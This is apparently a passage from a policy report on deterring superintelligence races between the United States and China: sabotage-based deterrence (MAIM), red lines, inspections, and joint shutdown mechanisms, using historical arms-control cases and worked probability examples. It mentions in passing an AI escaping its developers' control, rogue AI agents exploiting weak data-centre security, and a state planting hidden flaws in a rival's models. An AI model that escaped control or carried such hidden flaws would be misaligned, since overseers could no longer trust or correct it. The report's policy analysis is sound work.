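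Stopping a project is also much easier than protecting one. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals would have years to sabotage the construction, and insiders and hackers could still attack the finished site. A government that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, so it would not start one, even without a treaty.

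Hendrycks and Khoja think the alternatives to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are worse. They argue that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because neither country could check that the other had stopped. They also argue that an American crash programme to get superintelligence first would be easy to see from space and would invite an attack. Some critics object that threatening sabotage is coercive. They answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that the threat is self-defence. They hope MAIM would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to something more stable.

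The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD effective, including an unmistakable trigger, a clear view of incoming missiles, certainty about who launched them, and weapons that would survive to strike back. They argue that MAIM doesn't have these features in the same way.

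Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't be judged by MAD's requirements. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM it acts early to stop a project, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. A developer that expects sabotage also has a reason to hold back even if it will never find out who was responsible. They are right on both points, but MAIM still needs a clear trigger for sabotage and a clear view of rivals' progress. It probably needs them more than MAD did, since a state has to act on its estimate of that progress before any attack has begun.

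### Would China attack, and would America back down?

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) breaks the argument into three premises. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI). The second is that this expectation would lead China to attack American AI projects to prevent that outcome. The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The two countries could swap roles, or Russia could take China's place.

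Delaney gives the first premise a 70 per cent chance of being true. Automated research could turn a small American lead into a decisive one, and China spies on American companies well enough to notice. The main objection, from James Fearon, is that nuclear weapons would still protect China. In Kreps and colleagues, he points out that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that if a rival somehow built a perfect missile defence, the state could smuggle bombs into the rival's cities in advance. A disarming first strike would also have to work the first time, because nobody could test it.

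Current opinion in China also counts against the premise. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, says that most reports find Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. They see the race as gradual and think using AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. His 70 per cent is therefore partly a bet that they will change their minds as AI improves. If they did, they would have a reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that Chinese strategists see mutual vulnerability as the basis of stability between nuclear powers, and that superintelligence might let America escape it.

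Delaney gives the second premise a 60 per cent probability, counting it as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. Because of the commitment problem, China would find it hard to trust an American promise of restraint. Delaney suggests that America could build the promise into its AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. But he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint.

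Fear of retaliation might stop China from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might also prefer to let America do the expensive research and then copy it, and an attack would damage the work it hoped to steal. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks Beijing may expect to make better use of AGI than the Americans who invent it.

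Delaney also gives the third premise 60 per cent. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own AI as well. But American leaders might think that giving in would look weak, or that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. They could back down more easily by presenting the decision as a response to their own safety concerns.

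Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The same figures give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not attack effectively | 28% |
| China attacks effectively and America carries on | 17% |
| China attacks effectively and America backs down | 25% |

So for every three cases in which America backs down, there are about two in which it carries on after an effective attack, and some of those could end in a major war. The 25 per cent also leaves out cases in which the threat alone is enough. If American leaders foresaw an attack and never began to race, there would be no attack, and the second premise would be false even though MAIM had worked perfectly. The figure is better read as the chance that attacks force America to back down.

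Predicting that states will sabotage each other is also different from recommending it. Delaney compares three futures: MAIM leads to nuclear war, it produces a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and America races ahead alone. Choosing among them depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how far extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept some attacks on data centres, but someone who fears nuclear winter most would not.

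Delaney argues that people who want MAIM to work should make China more aware of the dangers of a race to superintelligence. Mueller advises nearly the opposite, that Washington should avoid overselling the military power of AGI while the United States leads an insecure rival. Both recommendations make sense for their purposes, since MAIM can deter only if governments are frightened enough to attack, while Mueller wants to prevent attacks.

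### Seven conditions for a threat to work

In April 2025 MIRI assessed MAIM against seven conditions drawn from research on deterrence. It agreed that states would respond if a rival were building superintelligence, but doubted that threats of sabotage would deter them from building it. The table lists MIRI's doubts alongside the replies Hendrycks and Khoja gave that September.

| Condition | MIRI's doubt | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
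|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line | General progress also makes AI better at AI research | States can add earlier red lines |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | Even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do | A recursion would probably take months or years |
| Rivals can communicate it clearly | Progress is gradual, so no step stands out | Vague threats also deter, and talks can clarify them |
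| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Sabotage slows a project but does not stop it | Big data centres and chip supply chains are fragile |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Open attacks could escalate | States will go far to avoid domination |
| The threatened cost exceeds the prize | A delay costs little compared with world dominance | Attacks can escalate, and protection is expensive |
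| The racing state weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could make leaders reckless | No state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response |

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks has suggested an intelligence recursion involving thousands of AIs as a specific red line. One advantage is that no ordinary consumer product requires a recursion. But AI takes over research gradually. Suppose it doubles the output of a company's researchers one year and multiplies it by ten the next, while people make fewer of the decisions. A rival would struggle to name the day the recursion began. A state could exploit this by "salami slicing", or taking many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that a company can cross into dangerous territory unintentionally, because a model built for programming may also turn out to be good at AI research.

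Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, but it would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

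These examples show that vague threats can deter acts that are easy for a country to avoid, such as taking down a foreign power grid. But AI companies move towards a recursion simply by improving their products, so to stay well clear of a vague line they would have to give up much of their ordinary progress.

A vague line also leaves the watching state unsure when to act. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND warned in 2025 that each side would watch the other with almost paranoid attention for the moment of danger. They said this could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats.

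The speed of a recursion matters because MAIM relies on starting with mild attacks and escalating to harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja write that in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, the critic they are answering, thinks it could take days or weeks. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days.

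Suppose a state needs a month to notice a recursion and another to confirm it. It then tries three increasingly severe attacks, waiting a month after each to see whether its rival stops. The whole response takes five months. If the recursion lasts two years, the state has plenty of time. If it lasts three months, it ends while the state is still waiting to see whether the mildest attack has worked, and if it lasts two weeks, it ends before the state notices it.

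A state that expected a recursion to take two weeks would therefore have to attack before the recursion began, based on evidence that the rival was preparing for one. That evidence would be much weaker than evidence of a recursion already under way, because a company preparing for a recursion buys the same chips and trains the same kinds of models as a company preparing a better product. There is no evidence from a real recursion to show how long one would take, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether there was time to wait.

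MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. These activities are slower and easier to see, so an attacker would have more time to respond. But this line would prevent a lot of useful AI work, so countries would have more reason to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier red lines, though they expect inspections to help enforce them.

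### Would a delay be enough?

Developers who discover sabotage can repair the damage and carry on, so MIRI expects attacks to cost a project time without ending it. An example with invented numbers shows why this may not deter a state that expects to dominate the world. Suppose a government can spend 10 on a project that will be worth 100 if it succeeds. If *q* is the probability that sabotage stops the project for good, racing is worthwhile when

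(1 − *q*) × 100 > 10, or *q* < 90%

The government would give up only if its rivals were at least 90 per cent sure of stopping the project. If they could only delay it, reducing the prize from 100 to 80, the government would race even if it knew sabotage was coming.

A threat of wider punishment would be more effective. Suppose that rivals who stopped the project would also destroy other things worth 50 to the government. Racing would then be worthwhile only when

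(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × 50 > 10, or *q* < 60%

MIRI thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment of this kind, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would make MAIM more dangerous, because threats to punish a state tend to escalate more easily than threats to stop it from getting what it wants.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise the related problem that a state may as well defy the threat, since at worst it would lose the AI programme it would have given up by obeying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. Sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods would push the state towards safer ones, and protecting the project would take money away from research. If the state ignored the early attacks, other countries would also learn how determined it was. These are reasonable arguments for sabotage as a way of slowing a dangerous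 project, but weaker ones for MAIM as deterrence, which is supposed to stop the project from starting.

The two sides also disagree about how many targets an attacker would have to hit. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the leading projects depend on a few huge data centres and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Interrupting one project would require hitting far fewer targets than crippling an entire industry. But if the attack left other companies' data centres intact, the government could take them over and start again.

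A delay matters more in a close race. If sabotage delays the leader by nine months and the follower not at all, it erases a six-month lead. But the leader can sabotage the follower too, and if both lose nine months, the gap stays the same. Both would finish later, which would help if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

### What players do in war games

Tabletop exercises have produced much the same result. A MIRI write-up describes two such games, one of them based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop either. Its author had never seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledged he had seen only a limited number.

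Katzke and Futerman, however, cite a game about the race to transformative AI in which states that fall behind regularly enter direct military conflict. The two patterns are compatible, since a follower whose sabotage fails to stop the leader may still be frightened enough to fight. But the rules of a game partly determine its results. For example, players will find that sabotage causes delays if the designers decide that a cyberattack sets a project back by a few months.

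RAND built a game called Breakwater to study this danger. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) explains that the game examines when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, what makes the competition more or less stable, and how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take. RAND describes its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

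RAND has far more experience with a simpler format. According to Girven, its researchers ran 52 two-hour exercises in about a year, using nine crisis scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders spent more than 1,400 hours playing them, which implies about 13 people per session. The exercises are meant to prepare officials for a crisis rather than to predict one.

One of these scenarios, Two Moonshots, bears directly on MAIM. Smith and colleagues report that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. This supports Mueller's point about the power of leaders' beliefs. It also suggests that officials who accepted MAIM's main premise might act before anyone had properly checked the evidence.

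### Threats that have to stay secret

Hendrycks and colleagues write that for MAIM to be stable, each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article arguing for MAIM, likewise calls on Washington to clarify its position on destabilising projects. A state can easily demonstrate its missiles by testing one in public, and the test won't make them easier to shoot down. But a secret way into a rival's network usually works only while the rival doesn't know about it. If the attacker proves that it has one, the target can close it.

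In the earlier example, a government gives up its project only if it thinks rivals have at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Suppose Chinese hackers could stop an American project 95 per cent of the time, but Washington thinks the chance is 40 per cent and so goes ahead. If Beijing described its access to convince Washington, American engineers would repair the weakness, and the true chance might fall to 30 per cent. Beijing therefore could not easily use its secret access to deter Washington from starting the project, though it could still use it to sabotage the project later.

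Early attacks meant as warnings face the same difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a mild attack can tell a rival that it has crossed a line. But Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault, because it does little diplomatic damage. The same attack can hardly do both, since a government receives no warning if its engineers blame faulty equipment. If the engineers recognise sabotage, they will search for other weaknesses, so each warning may leave the attacker less able to carry out the next threat.

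A state could partly solve this problem by revealing one method it can do without and keeping several others secret. Delaney suggests another partial solution, in which China plants hidden flaws in American models or merely claims that it has. The United States might then hesitate to trust those models in its armed forces, even if its engineers found no flaws. A false claim would be easy for China to make, but Washington might ignore it for that reason.

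Missiles avoid the secrecy problem, since everyone knows that both countries have them, but few people would expect a government to fire them at a nuclear power over a training run. A state would probably carry out the cyberattacks that MAIM also relies on, but it cannot prove that it is able to.

### Should states leave their AI projects vulnerable?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two sites for defence against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that a country able to shield itself from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a state that makes its AI project very hard to sabotage may seem to be preparing a bid for dominance, so they want the great powers to agree not to fortify their data centres. They warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm.

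The comparison is weaker for computer security, because security that keeps out saboteurs also keeps out thieves, whereas a missile defence only stops missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect AI models against terrorists and disloyal insiders, but think protecting them against a superpower is implausible. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that driving them out would weaken the companies. Delaney adds that weaker security could make bombing less likely, because a rival whose hackers can stop a project has less need for missiles.

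Leaving an AI project's security weak enough for a rival to spy on or sabotage it also lets the rival steal the model. A defender of MAIM, commenting on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, sees this theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between countries. But theft also creates another copy of a dangerous model, which terrorists might steal from the thief. Criminals and rogue AI agents could also exploit any weakness left open for Beijing's hackers.

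A company could try to separate the two risks by guarding its model closely while keeping its data centre above ground, with the cooling and power equipment exposed. The model would be hard to steal, and a rival could still destroy the site. But the rival would have no quiet way to stop the project, so it would have to choose between doing nothing and using the most dangerous kind of attack.

Vulnerability may also be hard to arrange. Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues that it reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter. American AI is spread across many sites and private companies, so making all of it vulnerable enough would be physically and politically difficult. Mueller also attributes nuclear vulnerability mostly to the physics that makes missile defence hard, and much less to any American wish to be vulnerable. The United States left the 1972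 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, yet it still cannot reliably stop a large Russian attack. An AI project that was vulnerable only by choice would give a rival much less lasting reassurance, because its owner could start protecting it at any time.

### Resilience or restraint instead

Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy that is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States could threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect its data centres and make its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would preserve the chance of an American victory, and that prospect would frighten China.

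*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a more cautious form of protection. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its rivals, without aiming to win the race or slow it. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when developments on both sides made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

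Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal promise by each country not to attack the other's AI progress. Each would also gather better intelligence and try not to fall decisively behind. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike would fail, whereas MAIM makes early strikes part of the system.

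Resilience might also help a country that loses the race. RAND's report comparing the AI contest to a pentathlon suggests that if the first countries to develop advanced AI suffer damaging accidents, a better-prepared follower could benefit more from AI over time. A government that believed this would have less reason to attack a leader.

But these strategies work only if the follower can survive a rival's lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. If a recursion instead produced overwhelming superiority in a few months, spare data centres and a promise of restraint would not protect the follower. Resilience also does little to stop a rival from losing control of its AI, which is one of the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent. However, resilience does not require anyone to detect a recursion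 correctly or to start a conflict based on a guess.

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions that make a race seem necessary but argue that these assumptions lead to restraint. If superintelligence would give America decisive military power, its rivals have a strong reason to steal from the American project to build it, or to attack the project. Theft would leave America without a secure lead, and rivals who could not steal the work might attack. America could avoid both outcomes only if its rivals did not see how important superintelligence is, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race. In the first case, America would not need to race. Secrecy would be very difficult, and a race that both sides thought they could win would leave no time for safety.

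They call the situation a trust dilemma. Each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, as in Abraham and colleagues' model when accelerating is dangerous enough. In Katzke and Futerman's example each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts the text.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

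10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9

A country would need to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival won't race in order to hold back itself. This assumes that racing alone is worth only 2 to the country. If it were worth 9, the country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident, and if it were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever it believed about its rival.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a country that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Evidence that the chance of China building it was only 5 per cent would reverse the decision. Spies could provide some of that evidence, but the leaders would have to believe that the spies had not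 missed a secret Chinese project.

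## Combining inspection with sabotage or joint shutdown

A spy who finds no secret project may have missed one. Inspectors can reduce that doubt, and an agreed way of shutting projects down can make it safer to act when some doubt remains. Neither would replace unilateral tools, because governments would keep spying after they signed an agreement and their hackers would still know how to break into data centres.

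### Multiplying detection by disruption

A rival can stop a breakout only if it notices the breakout in time and then manages to disrupt it:

chance of stopping a breakout = chance of detection × chance of disruption

Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies detect half of all breakouts and saboteurs stop half of those. Together they stop 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, of all breakouts. Raising either rate to 90 per cent increases the share stopped to 45 per cent, and raising both increases it to 81 per cent.

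The overall chance of success is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of disruption, so raising the lower of the two helps more. If detection is at 90 per cent and disruption at 20 per cent, ten more points of detection add 2 points to the overall chance, while ten more points of disruption add 9.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which make the two routes to 45 per cent very different. Suppose 10 of 100 suspicious projects are breakouts and the other 90 are harmless. Spies wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless projects, and inspectors only 1 per cent.

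| | Breakouts stopped, out of 10 | Harmless projects stopped, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Spying (50%) and sabotage (50%) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Spying (50%) and better sabotage (90%) | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Inspection (90%) and sabotage (50%) | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Inspection (90%) and better disruption (90%) | 8.1 | 0.8 |

Inspection and better sabotage each stop two more breakouts, but inspection wrecks about four fewer harmless projects, while better sabotage wrecks nearly four more.

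The example also leaves out retaliation. A state that relies on spies acts on 14 alarms, and one that relies on inspectors acts on about 10. If the state responds with sabotage, each response is an attack on a country that may retaliate. A shutdown that both countries agreed to in advance is not an attack, though the owner may still resent it.

The 81 per cent also applies only where inspectors can go and the shutdown mechanism works. If 40 per cent of breakouts happened at sites outside the agreement, where the old 25 per cent still applied, the overall chance would fall to 59 per cent. A state that planned to cheat would choose one of those sites, so the chance against that state might stay at 25 per cent. The agreement would still help if hiding made the project smaller or slower.

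Barnett and Scher argue that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if states can detect and respond to a dangerous project before it finishes. States could watch more closely, and they could also make a breakout take longer by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. If spies have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a project in any six months, stretching a breakout from six months to a year raises their chance of noticing it before it finishes to 75 per cent, even if their spying doesn't improve.

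### Spying on a rival that has agreed to be seen

On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow and signed the two SALT I agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither side had to admit inspectors. According to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of checking compliance without entering the other side's territory.

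The solution was to make spying part of the agreement. Under Article V of the interim agreement, reprinted in *1972 SALT I* (1972), each country would check the other with its own "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase for satellites and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

Under these promises, a photograph of a covered missile silo could be evidence of a breach, whatever was underneath the cover. Before 1972, an American analyst could conclude from such a photograph only that the Soviet Union wanted to hide something. The satellites still belonged to one side, but the other had now agreed to be observed.

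*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty, borrows this wording. For AI, it would presumably forbid states from blinding satellites or disguising a data centre's cooling equipment. Barnett and Scher suggest also banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. A promise like this seems to be among the least demanding joint measures, since it exposes little that satellites can't already detect and requires no inspectors. But it would not make hacking acceptable, because the 1972 text covers only methods consistent with international law, and a state that found an intruder in its network would hardly treat the intrusion as agreed observation.

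SALT I also shows how competition can shift when an agreement limits only what satellites can count. It froze launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the United States was then concentrating on fitting its missiles with multiple warheads. American and Soviet warhead totals kept rising for years. An AI agreement that limited only large buildings might similarly push effort into better algorithms, which satellites can't see.

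Spies can also tell inspectors where to look. Governments often keep their intelligence to themselves, because revealing it could expose an informant or show how good their satellites are. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international body can solve this problem if it keeps secrets well. A government gives the body its intelligence in confidence, and the body's experts analyse and act on it without publishing it.

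To test this, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence states disclosed to the IAEA and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. When the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing fits their explanation well. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy alone, because the IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s and the Cold War had just ended.

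Inspections can make a doubtful tip much more useful. With the invented numbers used above, spies raise 14 alarms and only 5 are right, or about 36 per cent. Suppose inspectors visit the site, and they recognise 90 per cent of real breakouts and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of harmless projects. The chance that the alarm is right rises to about 91 per cent if they find a breakout and falls to about 5.5 per cent if they don't.

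Carnegie and Carson warn that this arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence, because they choose which suspicions to pass on. Inspectors can limit that influence by checking what they receive. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency soon determined that they were forged, but this did not prevent the invasion.

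An AI inspectorate would need to protect companies' secrets as well as intelligence sources. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* applies the same argument to commercially sensitive information. The MIRI draft would create a division to receive intelligence and protect its sources, but another clause requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Taken literally, that clause would give China any report an American agency made about a suspicious Chinese site. American agencies would then have a strong reason to withhold their best evidence.

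### Can threats open the door to inspectors?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An owner who wants to run a large data centre undisturbed has a reason to prove that it is harmless, and a rival that receives the proof can leave ordinary AI services alone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this arrangement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. The treaty is a better example of openness than of leverage, because no country obtained those flights by threatening to attack.

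MIRI objects that the argument is circular. To make a threat, a state has to set a red line and know when its rival has crossed it. If only inspectors can see whether a recursion is under way, the state needs inspectors before it can credibly threaten to punish one, but it was supposed to get the inspectors by making the threat.

MIRI sees one possible solution in threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as other industries. But it calls this kind of coercion apparently unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that any openness obtained this way would need very careful checking.

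Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could start with rough red lines and the intelligence they already have, then make the lines more precise through talks. Better information would come in stages, so states would not need to be able to detect a recursion perfectly before making any threat.

The reply becomes stronger if the red line is a refusal to admit inspectors. A government may not know what is happening inside a giant data centre, but it can see the building and knows whether the owner has let anyone in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 such sites are hiding a breakout, and their owners all refuse inspection. Of the 90 harmless sites, 80 accept inspection because their owners would rather reveal some secrets than risk sabotage, and 10 refuse because their owners have other things to hide. A site that refuses then has a 50 per cent chance of hiding a breakout,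 compared with 10 per cent before the government knew whether it would accept.

This solves the circular problem for large, visible sites. It doesn't help with a hidden cluster, because a site has to be found before anyone can ask to inspect it and be refused. Half of the sites that refuse are still innocent, so refusal would be a much better justification for tougher questions or sanctions than for an attack.

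North Korea is a useful test because a threat did lead to monitoring there. In 1993, after receiving satellite images from the United States, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites that North Korea had not declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon. Talks followed instead, and that October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring. It also received fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors, so the threat was not its only reason to agree. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium elsewhere. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

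The case supports Hendrycks and Khoja on the main point, because outside intelligence was good enough to start the process before inspectors had full access. But it also fits the worry about sites outside an agreement. And North Korea in 1994 was a poor country that had not tested a bomb, whereas the United States and China would each be making demands of a nuclear superpower.

### When inspection data become a target list

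A state that admits inspectors because it fears sabotage has to consider how they might use what they learn. They might find out which hall holds the training cluster, how the cooling could fail and where the owner keeps its backups, all of which would help a saboteur. The location of a giant data centre matters little, because anyone can find it on a satellite image.

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after the chief UN weapons inspector reported that it was not cooperating. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let any return for almost four years. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the forces protecting Saddam Hussein. The bombs had hit several of those forces' buildings, so Iraq could reasonably argue that inspections had helped its enemies choose targets.

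The MIRI draft has the same weakness, because it would give the United States and China all the inspection data and also let them attack a forbidden project. A safer design would have the international inspectors keep the floor plans and technical records, and give governments only a finding about whether the site complied. Governments could ask for the evidence behind a finding of a breach, but they would not need the layout of every site that passed. Both superpowers would probably dislike this, because each wants to judge the evidence for itself.

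Inspections can also shorten a target list. If a government knows that one of ten data centres is running a forbidden project but not which one, it may have to attack all ten or none. If inspectors have cleared nine, it can leave those alone. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that inspections could keep a conflict confined to disabling AI projects. This is a benefit if an attack is coming anyway, but an easier and more limited attack may also be more tempting.

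### What a joint shutdown adds

The main advantage of a joint shutdown over sabotage is that states can undo it. If inspectors clear a site after three days, the owner can switch the chips back on. This lets states act on weaker evidence. Suppose that wrongly stopping a harmless project costs *F*, and failing to stop a real breakout costs *M*. Acting makes sense when the probability of a breakout, *p*, satisfies

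*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed breakout does 100 units of harm and a mistaken attack does 50, because it could start a war, a state should wait until it is 33 per cent sure of a breakout before attacking. If a mistaken pause does only 1 unit of harm, states should pause when they are about 1 per cent sure. They could therefore begin a joint shutdown much earlier, while a state relying on sabotage was still looking for a second source. A pause would do more harm if states misused it to hold each other back, and they would then need stronger evidence to begin one.

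Inspectors can also confirm that the project has stopped, which a saboteur often can't do. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to power off any chips whose use the technical body could not verify, and continuous monitoring, by inspectors or other approved methods, would confirm that the chips stayed off. This rule would shift the burden of proof from rivals, who would usually have to show that a project is dangerous, to the owner, who would have to make it possible to see that it isn't.

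However, a joint shutdown asks governments to trust each other most when they trust each other least. A government that switches off its own project needs to believe that its rival isn't continuing in secret. Suppose that stopping is worth 30 to a country if its rival has also stopped, but costs it 100 if the rival has a hidden project. If *q* is the probability of a hidden project, the country should stop only when

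30 × (1 − *q*) > 100 × *q*, or *q* < 23%

A state might agree to stop in a calm year, when it puts *q*, the probability that its rival has a hidden project, at 5 per cent, but refuse in a crisis, when it suspects a breakout and puts *q* at 40 per cent. Inspections could make stopping reasonable again. If inspectors who would detect 80 per cent of hidden projects find none, *q* falls from 40 to about 12 per cent.

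This works only if the inspection takes place. The MIRI draft would let inspectors into a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would first have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, has a better rule, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Yet no state asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that even a strong right to inspect may go unused when using it means publicly accusing another government.

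States could reduce the need for trust in a crisis by deciding beforehand what would trigger a shutdown. Barnett and Scher mention stock market circuit breakers as a possible model. In the United States, trading stops automatically for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent, except near the end of the trading day. This happened four times in March 2020. AI has no equivalent of a share index, but a rule could rely on something that sensors can measure, such as a monitor that stops transmitting or a site that uses more computing than it declared. Regular practice shutdowns would test the mechanism and get operators used to the idea that a pause isn't an attack.

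### Can states share a switch without sharing information?

A shutdown could work without inspections in a few situations. Two countries might decide that every declared cluster will stop for a month from an agreed date, whatever it is doing. An owner might ask for help after losing control of an AI, and nobody would need to investigate whether the danger is real. If chips stop working when their licences expire, refusing to renew the licences would also shut them down without fresh evidence.

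Outside these situations, the countries would have to act on their own spies' reports. Neither could check whether the other's call for a shutdown was honest, and the accused country would reject evidence it wasn't allowed to see.

Even a scheduled pause requires some shared information. A country can't know that its rival has stopped unless it knows roughly how many chips the rival has and whether the shutdown switch covers them all. The minimum seems to be a register of chips and a way to confirm that they are off. This is much less intrusive than a full inspection of code and training data and would expose fewer secrets.

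### Threats first or agreement first?

Hendrycks and Khoja would start with deterrence. They argue that states won't hurry to build a verification system without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would give them one. Deterrence could begin with what each country can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification". They are right that states lack a motive now, since the United States and China have not begun to negotiate inspections.

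Inspection may become harder the longer states wait. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that this may change as governments recognise what is at stake. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 H100 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, 370 in three and 40 in five. Small clusters are much harder to spot, so a project that is probably visible now could become very hard to find within about five years.

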